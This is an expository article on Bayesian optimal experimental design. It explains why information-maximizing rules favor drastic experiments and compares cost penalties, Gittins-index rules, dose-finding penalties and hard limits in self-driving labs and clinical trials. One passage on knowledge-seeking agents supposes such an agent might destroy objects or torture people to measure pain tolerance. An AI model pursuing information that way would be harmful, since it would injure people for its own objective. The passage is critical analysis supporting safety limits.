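# Costs, budgets and safety limits on information-seeking experiments, in theory and in self-driving laboratories

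## How experiments are chosen for their information, and why extreme ones can win

Optimal experimental design is the branch of statistics that deals with choosing which experiment to run before any data exist. A *design* is one full choice of the settings the experimenter controls, such as a dose, a temperature or the position of a sensor. *Optimal experimental design* (Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk, 2024) traces the field from the agricultural trials of the early twentieth century to current work in astronomy, nuclear physics and clinical medicine. It uses the word "experiment" broadly enough to include planning the route of an aircraft that carries instruments.

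In Bayesian experimental design, the experimenter represents current knowledge as a probability distribution and picks the experiment expected to narrow it most. This rule ranks experiments only by what they are expected to teach, so it can favor a destructive one. Loading a beam until it breaks, for example, reveals its strength far better than leaning on it does. Here, a *drastic* experiment is one that someone chooses for its information and that perturbs, damages or destroys what it acts on or something nearby. To limit such experiments, designers can penalize them, set a total budget, exclude dangerous designs, or add safeguards outside the algorithm. How well these measures work depends on why the rule favors extreme experiments.

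### The loop of choosing, observing and updating

Before the first trial, the experimenter needs a *prior* and a model of the experiment. The prior is a probability distribution over the possible values of the unknown quantity. The model gives the probability of each possible outcome for every design and every value of the unknown.

*Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) describes a cycle that starts from the prior. For each candidate design, a computer simulates outcomes in proportion to their probability under the model, calculates how much each outcome would narrow the prior, and takes the average. A person or a machine then runs the design with the highest average. Bayes' rule combines the result with the prior to give a *posterior*, the updated distribution, which becomes the prior for the next trial.

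Run this way, the cycle is greedy: it ignores how today's choice affects what tomorrow's trial can teach. Rainforth and colleagues describe newer methods that train a neural network beforehand on simulated experiments, with the total information from the whole series as the target. During the real experiment the trained network proposes each next design almost at once. (The older cycle could need a good deal of computing between trials, which also gave a person time to read the proposal.)

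### Expected information gain

The quantity that the computer averages is the drop in Shannon entropy, a measure of how widely a probability distribution spreads. Write θ for the unknown, d for the design and y for the outcome. The *expected information gain*, or EIG, is

EIG(d) = H(θ) − E[ H(θ | y, d) ]

Here H(θ) is the entropy before the experiment, H(θ | y, d) is the entropy after outcome y, and E is the average over the outcomes the model predicts. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For a bell-shaped distribution, a gain of one nat shrinks the standard deviation by a factor of about 2.7.

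This gain is an average over all possible results, so a single odd result can leave an experimenter less sure than before. Huan and colleagues note that the average gain is never negative, and that it is zero only when the outcome is statistically independent of θ.

The same quantity has a second form, the *mutual information* between θ and y:

EIG(d) = H(y | d) − E[ H(y | θ, d) ]

In words, this is the current unpredictability of the outcome minus the unpredictability that would remain for someone who already knew θ. A good experiment therefore has a result that is hard to predict now but would be easy to predict if θ were known. A coin toss is a poor experiment by this measure, because knowing θ would not help predict it. Extreme interventions often do well. For example, two theories of a beam may agree closely about how it behaves under a light load but disagree completely about how it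 behaves under ten times that load.

The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed the criterion in 1956. *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* describes his aim as comparing designs when one's purpose is simply to gain knowledge about a phenomenon. By 1972 Lindley had included the idea in a more general theory, in which the experimenter maximizes an expected *utility* and information is only one possible utility. Huan and colleagues write the utility as a function of the design, the outcome and the true value of θ, so it can include a cost, but the EIG does not.

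There is still a serious case for the EIG, which José Bernardo made in 1979. Suppose the purpose of inference is to report a probability distribution, and someone scores the report. If the score must reward honest reports and depend only on the probability that the report gave to the truth, it has to be logarithmic, and the EIG follows from that. The EIG also ranks experiments the same way whether the experimenter measures θ in grams or in the logarithm of grams. Rainforth and colleagues call it the most commonly used objective and typically the best-performing one. Newer work, including *A Geometric Approach to Optimal Experimental Design* (2025) and *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026), still starts from it.

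The EIG measures information about a chosen quantity, θ, and the best experiment can change a lot with that choice. Huan and colleagues consider a single sensor in a square region where a substance spreads from an unknown source and drifts toward one corner. If θ is the location of the source, the best positions for the sensor are some way out from the centre of the square. If θ is instead the later concentration at one particular spot, the best position is quite different. The calculation doesn't include anything outside θ, such as the condition of the sensor afterwards.

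An older tradition uses no priors and works with the *Fisher information matrix*, which measures how sharply the probability of the data changes as the parameters change. The sharper the change, the better the data distinguish nearby parameter values. In a linear model, the inverse of the matrix is the covariance of the ordinary least-squares estimate. Matrices can't generally be ranked directly, so the designer reduces each one to a single number. A *D-optimal* design is the allocation of trials that maximizes the determinant, which gives the smallest joint confidence region for the parameters. When the model is linear and every distribution is Gaussian, maximizing the EIG picks the same design as the Bayesian form of D-optimality, which adds the information in the prior to the Fisher matrix.

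### A straight line has no stopping point

Suppose an experimenter wants to learn θ from a measurement y = θx + noise. The experimenter chooses x, which might be a voltage, a load or a concentration. The prior for θ is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise is also Gaussian with variance 1.

Before the trial, y has variance x² + 1: the x² comes from not knowing θ, and the 1 comes from the noise. Someone who knew θ would face the noise alone, with variance 1. The entropy of a Gaussian is half the logarithm of its variance plus a constant, and in the subtraction the constants cancel, which leaves

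EIG(x) = ½ ln(1 + x²)

| Setting x | EIG in nats | Standard deviation of θ afterwards | Trials at x = 1 that would teach as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.31 | 0.10 | 100 |
| 100 | 4.61 | 0.01 | 10,000 |

The last column shows why large values of x are attractive. Running n trials at x = 1 yields ½ ln(1 + n) of information, so a single trial at x = 10 is as informative as a hundred at x = 1. The signal grows with x while the noise stays the same size, so anyone who pays per trial has a strong reason to increase x.

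Once x is well above 1, returns diminish, with each tenfold increase adding about 2.3 nats. But the slope of the curve, x/(1 + x²), is positive for every positive x, so a larger setting always gives a higher EIG. Noisier readings at high settings would not change this by themselves. If the noise variance grew as 1 + x²/100, the EIG would approach a limit just below 2.31 nats but never stop rising, so the largest x would still be best, though by a shrinking margin.

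A real dial has a limit, so the optimum is at that limit. Rainforth and colleagues state the general result that in linear regression the EIG is always greatest at the extremes of the inputs, whatever prior the experimenter chose, so knowing more beforehand does not make the preferred experiment less extreme. If the line also has an unknown intercept, the D-optimal plan puts half the trials at each end of the range and none in between. Widening the range moves the trials outward.

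Rainforth and colleagues raise the point as a worry about wrong models. If the true relation is a straight line, trials at the two ends are fine. If it bends in the middle, an experimenter who never tests the middle will not find out. Damage can also make the model wrong. A spring stretched past its elastic limit no longer obeys y = θx, and a burned sample has no θ left to measure. The trial at x = 100 yields 4.61 nats only if the straight line still holds there, and the experimenter often has the least reason to trust it in that region.

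### A curve that saturates

Extremes do not always win. Toxicologists often work with yes-or-no outcomes: the beetle died or it lived, the exposed animal's offspring showed a defect or did not. The usual model is a *logistic* curve with two parameters, β₀ and β₁. Set η = β₀ + β₁x for dose x, and the probability of a response is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−η))

which climbs from near 0 at low doses to near 1 at high ones and then flattens. The amount that one subject can reveal about η is proportional to p(1 − p). It peaks where half the subjects respond and fades to almost nothing at either end, since a response that was certain in advance carries no news.

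Cui (2022), in *D-Optimal Approximate Design for Binary Regression and Quantal Response in Toxicology Studies*, works out what follows. With equal numbers of subjects at two doses, the determinant of the Fisher matrix is proportional to

p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂) · (η₁ − η₂)²

The last factor grows as the two doses move apart, just as in the straight-line case, but the other factors shrink as the doses move onto the flat parts of the curve. The determinant is largest with half the subjects at each of η = ±1.5434, where the response probabilities are about 0.18 and 0.82. Doses at η = ±5, where fewer than 1% and more than 99% of subjects respond, give a determinant about one forty-fifth as large. The shape of the curve therefore limits how extreme the best doses are, even without an added penalty.

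If the response is toxicity, the optimal design gives half the subjects a dose that harms about four in five of them, and half of all subjects in the trial come to harm. Swapping p and 1 − p does not change the determinant, so the optimal design would be the same if the response were a cure.

Milder doses give less information. Two doses that harm 5% and 20% of subjects give roughly one-eleventh of the D-optimal plan's determinant, so the trial would need about 3.3 times as many subjects to match it. The total number of people harmed would then fall only a little, to about 41 for every 50 under the D-optimal plan. The highest risk any subject faces would fall much more, from 82%, which half the subjects face under the D-optimal plan, to 20%.

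These doses also depend on a guess, because the Fisher matrix of a nonlinear model depends on the parameters that the experiment is supposed to estimate. The designer plugs in plausible values and gets a design that is optimal only for those values, which statisticians call a *local* design. If the guess has the midpoint of the curve right but the true slope is twice as steep, the dose expected to harm 82% of subjects harms about 96%. The target probabilities also depend on which S-shaped curve is chosen. For the probit model, which uses the normal distribution in place of the logistic, Cui's two-point design has response probabilities of about 0.13 and 0.87.

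### Agents whose only goal is to learn

Both examples involve only a couple of numbers and one adjustable setting. Theorists have also studied the limiting case, a *knowledge-seeking agent*, which is an idealized agent that acts in an unknown environment with no goal except to learn about it. Orseau introduced the idea in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, describing an agent that needs no teacher or rewards and aims to explore its entire world optimally. An ordinary reinforcement learner, which chooses actions for their reward, has to divide its effort between collecting reward and finding out where more might be, whereas *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that a knowledge-seeking agent can devote all its effort to exploration.

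How a knowledge-seeking agent behaves depends on what counts as knowledge. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, distinguish two kinds of agent. An entropy-seeking agent seeks observations it cannot predict. This works in a deterministic world, where every surprising observation is informative, but fails in a noisy one, because pure noise never becomes predictable. An information-seeking agent seeks observations that it expects to change its beliefs about which environment it is in. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, defined this agent and showed that it does not treat noise as information. Its objective is again the EIG, with θ standing for the whole environment.

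In *AIXIJS*, Aslanides (2016) tested entropy-seeking agents and an information-seeking agent in a simulated 10-by-10 maze where one tile produced random observations. The entropy-seeking agents got stuck on the noise and stopped exploring, while the information-seeking agent explored the maze normally.

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter also showed that their agent avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps. An agent stuck in a trap has little left to discover and loses the chance to learn what lies elsewhere. This is probably the best safety argument for pure information-seeking, because nobody had to add the caution by hand. The same reasoning gives the agent some motive to preserve things it has not yet studied, such as an unread library.

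But the objective protects things only insofar as they are useful for the agent's own future learning, and it contains no term for damage to others. If the agent has learned all it can from an object, has plenty more like it, or would learn more by taking it apart than by leaving it whole, the objective gives it no reason to leave the object intact. *Godseed* (2014) concludes that a machine that cared only about understanding the world might torture people to measure their tolerance for pain. This is a thought experiment, and nobody could build the ideal agent as defined, because it relies on a prior over all computable environments that no computer can evaluate exactly. Still, the reasoning is hard to fault on its own terms, because how much pain people can stand is a fact about the world, and measuring it directly would be informative.

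Some kinds of explorer lack even this agent's care for itself. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved, under an assumption about the environment, that reward-seeking agents end up destroyed or incapacitated if they explore enough to guarantee eventual optimality in every environment.

### From theory to the laboratory

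Today's *self-driving laboratories* are much narrower than this. They join automated equipment to an algorithm that uses past results to choose and run the next experiment. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, describes the cycle as prediction, selection of an experiment, physical execution, measurement, learning and renewed selection, all within a domain that people set in advance. King traces the architecture to Eve, a robot for early-stage drug discovery. Eve's predecessor, Adam, chose and ran experiments on yeast to distinguish between rival hypotheses about its genes, which is close in spirit to maximizing the EIG. Many later laboratories use *Bayesian optimization* instead. It picks trials one at a time, usually to find the best material or recipe rather than to learn everything about the space, so information is only part of the basis for its choices. It still runs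 trials where the model is uncertain, because the best recipe might be there. King counts among the field's dangers that it could connect scientific reasoning directly to dangerous physical actions. This could happen because the calculation's output goes to a pump or a furnace, and a person may never look at it.

Anyone who builds such a laboratory will want to add a cost or a limit to the bare objective. In the straight-line example, that means deciding how many nats would justify a given amount of harm, or at what value of x the dial has to stop. Neither number follows from ½ ln(1 + x²), so someone has to find it elsewhere, often for settings that nobody has tried yet. Do the added costs and limits remove the drive toward drastic experiments, or do they move the difficulty from choosing the experiment to writing the penalty or limit?

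## Subtracting or dividing by cost

The simplest way to fix a rule that ignores harm is to include harm in the objective as a cost. On this view, a cracked furnace, a ruined sample or a poisoned patient is a cost of the experiment, like electricity, and an experimenter who leaves it out has given the computer the wrong problem. Lindley's general theory already allowed for such costs. An experimenter can subtract the cost from the information gained or divide the information by the cost, and the choice matters more than one might expect.

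### What an experiment is worth to a decision

In the 1960s Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer popularized valuing an experiment by how much it improves a later decision. The *expected value of sample information* is the average payoff from acting after seeing the result, minus the average payoff from acting without it. The experiment is worth running only if this value exceeds its cost.

Take the straight-line experiment again, y = θx + noise, and suppose that θ is the profit from a new process that a company can adopt or drop. The prior for θ has mean 0, so acting straight away is worth nothing on average. A company that runs one trial first, and adopts the process only if the estimate comes out positive, can expect a profit of

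0.399 · x / √(1 + x²)

The expected profit is 0.282 at x = 1, 0.397 at x = 10 and 0.399 at x = 100. Even a company that knew θ exactly could expect no more than 0.399. Moving from x = 10 to x = 100 adds 2.3 nats of information but only 0.002 of profit, so almost any added cost would make the move not worthwhile. With a cost of 0.005x² in the same units as the profit, the best setting is about x = 2.4. Much of the appeal of extreme settings comes from valuing information for its own sake, and it weakens once information is valued by what it is used for.

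A laboratory mapping a new family of alloys, for example, often does not know which decisions its data will serve or what losses a wrong decision would cause. The usual compromise is to keep the expected information gain (EIG) and express harm in the same unit, nats.

### Pricing the straight-line experiment

Suppose the harm grows with the square of the setting, as the heat in a resistor grows with the square of the voltage. The objective becomes

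½ ln(1 + x²) − λx²

where λ is the *penalty weight*, the number of nats that would justify one unit of x². The slope is zero at x² = 1/(2λ) − 1, which gives the following settings.

| Penalty weight λ | Best x | EIG in nats | Cost in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 1.15 | 0.45 |
| 0.005 | 9.95 | 2.30 | 0.50 |
| 0.0005 | 31.6 | 3.45 | 0.50 |

Subtracting the cost therefore gives the dial a finite best setting. If the prior variance of θ is V instead of 1, the best x² is 1/(2λ) − 1/V. Greater initial uncertainty makes the experiment more valuable and raises the best x, but never above √(1/(2λ)), which is 3.16 when λ is 0.05. This limit depends only on λ, which is an advantage of subtraction.

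However, the weight λ has to be set correctly. Dividing λ by ten raises x² from 9 to 99, which multiplies the harm by eleven but only doubles the information. The column of costs does not show this increase, because the weighted cost λx² stays just under 0.5 nats at every λ below 0.05. The form of the cost also matters: if the harm is 0.05x instead of 0.05x², the best setting of x is 19.95 instead of 3.

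Under the quadratic cost, nine trials at x = 1 give 1.15 nats and cost 0.45, the same as a single trial at x = 3. The objective therefore scores the two options equally, and any fixed charge per trial, such as a technician's time, makes the single, harsher trial score higher.

Cheng and Huan (2025), in *Optimal Stopping for Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design*, use nearly the same problem as a benchmark. Their prior for θ has a standard deviation of 3, and x can range from 0.1 to 3. With no cost per trial, the neural network they trained ran every trial it was allowed and set x to about 2.94. (Its output could approach 3 but not reach it.) At a cost of 0.25 nats per trial, the best plan is to stop after two trials, and at 0.5 it is to stop after one. The cost does not depend on x, so it reduces the number of trials but not their severity, and each trial that is run should still be at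 x = 3.

Cheng and Huan also prove a general stopping rule, which ends the series as soon as the reward for stopping now is at least as large as the expected value of continuing. A fixed threshold, such as stopping at 1.8 nats net of costs, does worse because it doesn't account for what later experiments could add. The better rule was hard to learn because the network chose poor experiments early in training. Continuing therefore looked worthless, so the network stopped early and never discovered good later experiments. Cheng and Huan solved this by overriding the decision to stop during the first part of training.

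Dividing information by cost avoids having to choose λ. If every cost rises a thousandfold, the ranking of experiments stays the same, so nats and dollars don't need a common unit. In the running example, however, dividing by x² gives a ratio close to 0.50 for tiny settings, 0.35 at x = 1 and 0.02 at x = 10. The best experiment by this measure is therefore the smallest one possible, which does no harm but yields almost no information.

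Adding a fixed charge per trial solves this problem. Dividing by 1 + x² puts the best setting at √(e − 1), or about 1.31, where the trial yields half a nat. But the best setting now depends on the size of the fixed charge. Raising it from 1 to 100 moves the best x to about 6, because when a trial is expensive to start, it makes sense to get more information from it. Expensive facilities thus have a reason to run more harmful experiments, even when the harm per unit of x² is the same.

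The ratio is still in use. *Designing Informative Actions* (2026) scores each experiment an AI research agent proposes by dividing the information it would yield, in nats, by its cost. Any experiment over budget scores zero. The cost counts the resources used for setup, interventions and repeat runs, but not damage.

### Improvement per unit cost and Pandora's box

The goal of Bayesian optimization is to find the best design, so it replaces the EIG with other measures of a trial's worth. A common measure is *expected improvement*, the average amount by which a trial would beat the best result so far, counting a failure to beat it as zero. In 2012, Snoek, Larochelle and Adams divided expected improvement by the trial's cost. The resulting improvement per unit cost became the most popular cost-aware rule, according to *Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index* (Xie,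 Astudillo and colleagues, 2024).

In 2021 Astudillo and colleagues showed that dividing by cost can do arbitrarily worse than the best policy, because it keeps sampling low-cost designs of little value. Xie and colleagues add that when all trials cost the same, the rule makes the same choices whether that cost is 0.0001 or 1,000,000. They also say that it works well on many practical problems.

Their alternative comes from an economics puzzle that Martin Weitzman solved in 1979. A searcher faces several closed boxes, each with a known opening cost and a known distribution of prizes. As *The Gittins Index* (2025) explains, the searcher pays for every box opened but keeps only one prize. Weitzman's solution gives each box a number, now called its *Gittins index*. The index is the value g at which the expected improvement over g equals the cost of opening the box. The searcher opens the box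 with the highest index, and stops once the best prize found so far is at least as large as the index of every unopened box.

Suppose box A costs 1 to open and box B costs 25. A holds either 10 or nothing, and B holds either 200 or nothing, all with equal chances. Expected improvement per unit cost is 5 for A and 4 for B, so the ratio rule opens A. A searcher with only 25 to spend can then no longer afford B, and the expected net gain is 4 instead of 75. The Gittins indices are 8 for A and 150 for B, so the Gittins rule opens B first. If both costs rise tenfold, the ratio rule still opens A first, although A now costs 10 for an expected prize of 5. Both Gittins indices, however, fall below zero, so a searcher who follows them and is free to open nothing opens neither box.

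The index depends on the level of costs as well as their ratio. Although it handles costs better than the ratio rule, it can lead to more drastic experiments when the prize is large enough. Suppose opening box B means a furnace run that may crack the vessel, and the cost of 25 accounts for that risk. The index selects the furnace run, which the ratio rule would have put off.

The penalty weight comes back here too. Xie and colleagues multiply the costs by λ, and show that for small λ the index of a design is roughly

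μ + σ √(2 ln(σ / (λc)))

where μ is the predicted result, σ is the uncertainty of the prediction and c is the cost. With σ = 1 and λ = 0.0001, the square root is about 4.3 for a trial of cost 1 and about 3.0 for a trial of cost 100. A hundredfold difference in cost is therefore worth only 1.3 standard deviations of uncertainty. Someone who sets a low weight has kept cost in the formula and taken away most of its influence.

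Weitzman's solution is optimal only when the boxes are independent, but in a laboratory one result usually changes the predictions for similar designs. Xie and colleagues recompute the indices after each trial and treat the outcome as an approximation. In their tests, the method matched or beat the alternatives on most problems of moderate difficulty, including simulations of pest control and lunar landing, but it did poorly on one in which a robot pushes objects.

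*Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2025) turns the same idea into a rule for stopping the search when no untried design has an expected improvement greater than its cost. This is Raiffa and Schlaifer's rule, looking one trial ahead. It also partly fixes the ratio rule's defect, because whether the ratio exceeds 1 depends on how high the costs are. The paper proves that a search using this rule does no worse on average, once costs are counted, than stopping after the first trial. The rule ranked among the best three of seven on 21 to 28 of 35 tasks in tuning machine-learning models, depending on the settings. Simpler rules did better on two of three image datasets.

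Xie and colleagues say that the user sets λ before the search begins. For example, someone willing to use 1,000 seconds of computing for an extra 0.01 of accuracy would set λ to 0.00001 per second. This is reasonable for computing time, because cloud providers charge for it. When the cost is uncertain, the rule uses its expected value, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing the furnace counts the same as a certain loss of one-thousandth of the furnace's value.

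The newest extension covers trials that run in stages, each with its own cost, such as a training run that can be paused at a checkpoint. Loading a beam step by step has the same structure, and the experimenter can stop before the beam breaks. *The Staged Pandora's Box* (Vu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives an index that is optimal for staged trials when the candidates are independent. It also shows that, without independence, no rule that scores candidates one by one can always choose the best first trial. Two problems can look identical when each candidate is examined separately but have different best first trials, because in one of them a reading on one candidate also gives information about another.

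### Penalties in dose-finding trials

The strongest practical case for putting harm in the objective comes from early clinical trials, where the cost falls on people and the two obvious alternatives both look bad. A purely informative design, like the one for the logistic curve, takes no account of how many subjects it harms. The usual alternative is what statisticians call a *best intention* design, which gives each new patient the dose that currently looks best. Sverdlov, Ryeznik and Wong (2025), in *LORDs*, report that most early dose-finding trials work this way, to protect the participants, and that trial teams rarely use optimal designs directly. They also warn that the good intention can backfire, since a trial that learns little about the best dose may not give its patients the best dose either. (Their own remedy is to cap the dose.)

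Vladimir Dragalin and Valerii Fedorov worked on a middle course in 2006. Dragalin, Fedorov and Wu, in *Adaptive Model-Based Approach for Designing Dose-Finding Studies*, describe the aim as estimating the dose-response curve as accurately as ethical concerns for the patients allow. Cui, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Failure of Optimal Design Theory?*, set out the penalty from this line of work. If p_E is the probability that a dose is effective and p_T the probability that it is toxic, each patient at that dose adds

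φ = p_E^(−C_E) · (1 − p_T)^(−C_T)

to the total. The exponents C_E and C_T set how heavily the design counts a lack of effect and a toxic reaction. The designer then divides the Fisher information matrix by the average penalty and maximizes the result. If both exponents are zero, φ is 1 for everybody and the ordinary optimal design returns.

This is a ratio, but it does not shrink the experiment to nothing, because the penalty is never below 1 and so includes a fixed amount for every patient. An ineffective dose also has a high penalty, since φ grows without limit as p_E approaches zero. The penalty is therefore lowest for a dose that tends to work without doing harm, which is not necessarily the smallest dose.

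The effect of the toxicity exponent is easy to see on the logistic curve when C_E is zero. The table compares D-optimal designs that reach the same precision as an unpenalized trial with 100 subjects.

| C_T | Chance of toxicity at the two doses | Share of subjects on the higher dose | Subjects needed | Subjects harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% and 82% | 50% | 100 | 50 |
| 1 | 9% and 58% | 31% | 130 | 31 |
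| 2 | 6% and 44% | 26% | 172 | 27 |
| 10 | 1.5% and 15% | 18% | 538 | 22 |

An exponent of 1 is worthwhile, because 30 extra subjects spare 19 people from harm. The gains then shrink, and going from 2 to 10 triples the size of the trial to spare five more. The worst risk that anyone faces keeps falling as the exponent rises. With an exponent of 1, nearly a third of the subjects still get a dose that harms more than half of those who take it. A trial team that wanted no one to face a risk above 20% would need an exponent well above 2. The team could find this out only by working through a table like this one, which assumes that they already know the curve.

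The drift toward milder doses is an example of a general result. *Penalized optimal designs for dose-finding* (Pronzato, 2010) shows that, for suitable cost functions, raising the coefficient on cost concentrates the doses of an optimal design around the points of lowest cost. A related paper, *Penalized and response-adaptive optimal designs. Application to dose finding*, adds that the estimates still converge on the true values when the experimenter uses earlier results to choose each dose, provided the doses come from a finite list. So even a strong penalty need not prevent accurate estimates in a long trial.

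### Ten thousand simulated trials

*Best Intention Designs in Dose–finding Studies* (Fedorov, Flournoy and colleagues, 2011) compares the penalized approach with best intention designs. Doses are scaled to run from −1 to 1, with the best dose at 0. In the quadratic model, the average response at dose x is 1 − x², which peaks at the best dose, and each patient's response has noise of variance 1. The first three patients receive the doses −1, 0 and 1. After that, the best intention design fits a quadratic curve to the data and assigns the next patient the dose at the estimated peak.

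The penalized design gives the next patient the dose x that maximizes

Var(x) − m · φ(x) / Σφ

Here Var(x) is the current uncertainty about the average response at dose x, m is the number of unknown parameters, and Σφ is the total penalty so far. The penalty φ(x) is the squared distance from the estimated best dose, plus a fixed amount c for each patient, set at 0.10. A dose far from the estimated best dose is therefore allowed if the uncertainty about the response there is large enough.

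They ran 10,000 simulations of each set-up. The table gives the share of runs in which the predicted best dose was stuck at one end of the range after 100 patients, and the average total penalty over 400 patients.

| Model | Opening group | Stuck: best intention | Stuck: penalized | Mean penalty: best intention | Mean penalty: penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 1.9% | 0% | 13.1 | 4.2 |
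| Straight line | 8 | 0% | 0% | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Quadratic | 3 | 11.3% | 0% | 71.1 | 7.2 |
| Quadratic | 12 | 1.8% | 0% | 29.1 | 4.9 |
| Quadratic, yes-or-no outcome | 6 | 6.5% | 0.1% | 57.0 | 9.8 |
| Quadratic, yes-or-no outcome | 24 | 0.9% | 0% | 24.2 | 4.2 |

Adding more patients doesn't free the stuck runs. In the quadratic model with an opening group of three, 10.9% of runs were still stuck after 400 patients. If unlucky early results put the estimated peak at one end of the dose range, every later patient gets that dose, and the data give no more information about the shape of the curve elsewhere. The mistake then looks like convergence, which Fedorov and colleagues consider especially dangerous because a practitioner could confidently recommend the wrong dose. A design that puts no value on information can end up harming more patients than one that gives some patients doses chosen for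 learning.

A larger opening group narrows the gap, as the table shows, because it provides more information at the start. But with an opening group of 12 in the quadratic model, eight patients receive the most extreme doses before adaptation starts.

The penalty totals are hard to reconcile with a fixed charge of 0.10 per patient. According to the paper's caption, the totals include this charge, but 400 charges of 0.10 add up to 40, which is more than most of the totals. Leaving the charge out does not remove the discrepancy, because the paper also proves that in the straight-line model the optimal penalized doses have an average squared distance of c from the best dose. With c = 0.10, that again adds up to 40 over 400 patients, but the table gives 4.2. A charge of 0.01 would fit much better, so there may be an error somewhere. The shares of stuck runs are firmer evidence than the tenfold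 difference between 71.1 and 7.2, because they do not depend on how the penalties were added up.

A penalty can make drastic experiments rarer without making them milder, as the quadratic model shows. Without a penalty, the D-optimal design sends two-thirds of the patients to the two ends of the dose range. With the quadratic penalty and c = 0.10, the optimal long-run share at the ends is about 15%, and everyone else gets the best dose. The extreme doses stay at the ends of the range because the determinant grows with the sixth power of the distance from the best dose, and the cube of the penalty, which divides it, grows no faster. Cases like this are why Pronzato's result covers only suitable cost functions. On the logistic curve, by contrast, the toxicity exponent did pull the upper dose inward.

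Defenders of best intention designs have a reasonable case for at least some trials. When the goal is to find the dose that produces a preset response, as in the search for a maximum tolerated dose, simple fixes are enough. Bounding the estimated slope of the curve keeps the runs from getting stuck, and Fedorov and colleagues calculate that the total squared distance from the target then grows only with the logarithm of the number of patients. Under an unpenalized D-optimal design, it grows in direct proportion to the number of patients. When the goal is to locate a peak, they find no fix that works as well and recommend the penalized design.

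All of this evidence comes from simulated patients whose responses follow the fitted model. Optimal designs have done less well in real experiments. Cui and colleagues tested designs on sea urchin embryos and found that the optimal ones often failed to give better estimates than a toxicologist's conventional choice of doses. They attribute this partly to genetic shifts between batches of embryos. The penalty for harm also depends heavily on who bears it, and in these experiments the death of an embryo in effect carried none. The toxicologists wanted a dose that was certain to kill every embryo, as a reference point, so one of the designs reserved 22.5% of its second stage for that dose.

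### Choosing the weight

For human trials someone does have to choose a weight, and Metelkina and Pronzato (2017), in *Information-Regret Compromise in Covariate-Adaptive Treatment Allocation*, offer some help. They consider trials that compare several treatments for patients who differ in age, medical history and so on. Their objective is

(1 − α) · information − α · regret

where regret is the average loss in the probability of success from not giving each patient the best treatment. At α = 1 only regret counts, which is the best intention design, and they note that it can end up giving the worst treatment to every later patient.

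Metelkina and Pronzato show that, for weights α below 1, maximizing this objective is equivalent to maximizing information under a limit on regret. Each weight corresponds to a limit, and vice versa. An ethics committee that doesn't know how many nats of information a patient's recovery is worth can therefore state how much regret it would tolerate, and a statistician can find the matching α. Metelkina and Pronzato also derive bounds on the regret that a given α can lead to, which helps with the search.

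Likewise, in the straight-line experiment, a weight of λ = 0.05 and a limit of 9 on x² both give x = 3. But they match only for one particular model. If the noise variance is 4 instead of 1, the weight gives x² = 6, while the limit still gives x² = 9.

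## Budgets and fixed limits on what may be tried

A *hard limit* is a rule that excludes some designs entirely. Its main attraction is that it holds regardless of the noise, the prior or the value of the result. With a limit of 9 on x², for example, the computer compares only the designs that meet the limit, however informative the others might be. A penalty can allow a very harmful experiment if the expected information gain is large enough.

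Medical ethics sets a fixed limit of this kind. The Declaration of Helsinki (World Medical Association, 1964) accepts that the main purpose of medical research is to generate knowledge, but holds that this purpose "can never take precedence over the rights and interests of individual research participants". Someone who accepts that rule does not need to decide how many nats of information would justify an injury.

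Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) also argue in *Position* that, when training neural networks, stated limits make designers more accountable than weighted penalties do. A stated limit is a true-or-false claim that other people can check and dispute, and anyone who relaxes it has to change a visible number. Lowering a penalty weight also relaxes the requirement, but it can pass for routine tuning. In an experiment, an inspector can check whether x ever went above 3, but not whether 0.05 nats was the right penalty per unit of x².

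Even when some weight would match the limit, finding it can also take a lot of work. In an example from Ramirez and colleagues, at least half of a network's parameters had to be zero, and it took seven full training runs to find a weight that met this requirement without overshooting. Their argument covers only non-negotiable requirements, and they concede that a limit met on the training data may not hold on new data.

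### Capping each trial or capping the total

In the straight-line experiment, a cap of 3 on x puts every trial at x = 3. With a budget for total harm over many trials, the best way to divide it among the trials depends on how harm is counted, because the total information is ½ ln(1 + S), where S is the sum of x² over all the trials.

| Harm counted per trial | Total budget | All spent on one trial | All spent on trials at x = 1 |
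|---|---|---|---|
| x | 9 | x = 9, 2.20 nats | 9 trials, 1.15 nats |
| x² | 9 | x = 3, 1.15 nats | 9 trials, 1.15 nats |
| x⁴ | 81 | x = 3, 1.15 nats | 81 trials, 2.20 nats |

Under a budget, a single harsh trial is the better choice if the counted harm rises more slowly than x², and many mild trials are better if it rises faster. A budget limits the total counted harm, but a single trial can still use all of it, so an experimenter who worries about the worst single trial needs a separate cap on x.

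### Plans drawn up in advance

Budgets are common in industry. *An adaptive discretization algorithm for locally optimal experimental design with constraints* (Schmid, Seufert and colleagues, 2026) describes typical cases from chemical engineering, where experiments must not take too much time or material, or must yield a product pure enough to use again. The paper's algorithm starts with a short list of candidate experiments and finds the most informative plan that can be made from them within the limits. It then searches the full range of settings for an experiment that would improve the plan, adds it to the list and repeats until no addition would help by more than a small margin.

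Every intermediate plan in this method satisfies the limits. An older method by Gaivoronski guarantees this only in the long run, so a user who stopped it early could end up with a plan that breaks them. Many of these limits apply to an average over the whole plan, so a plan can meet a yield target even though some of its runs fall well short.

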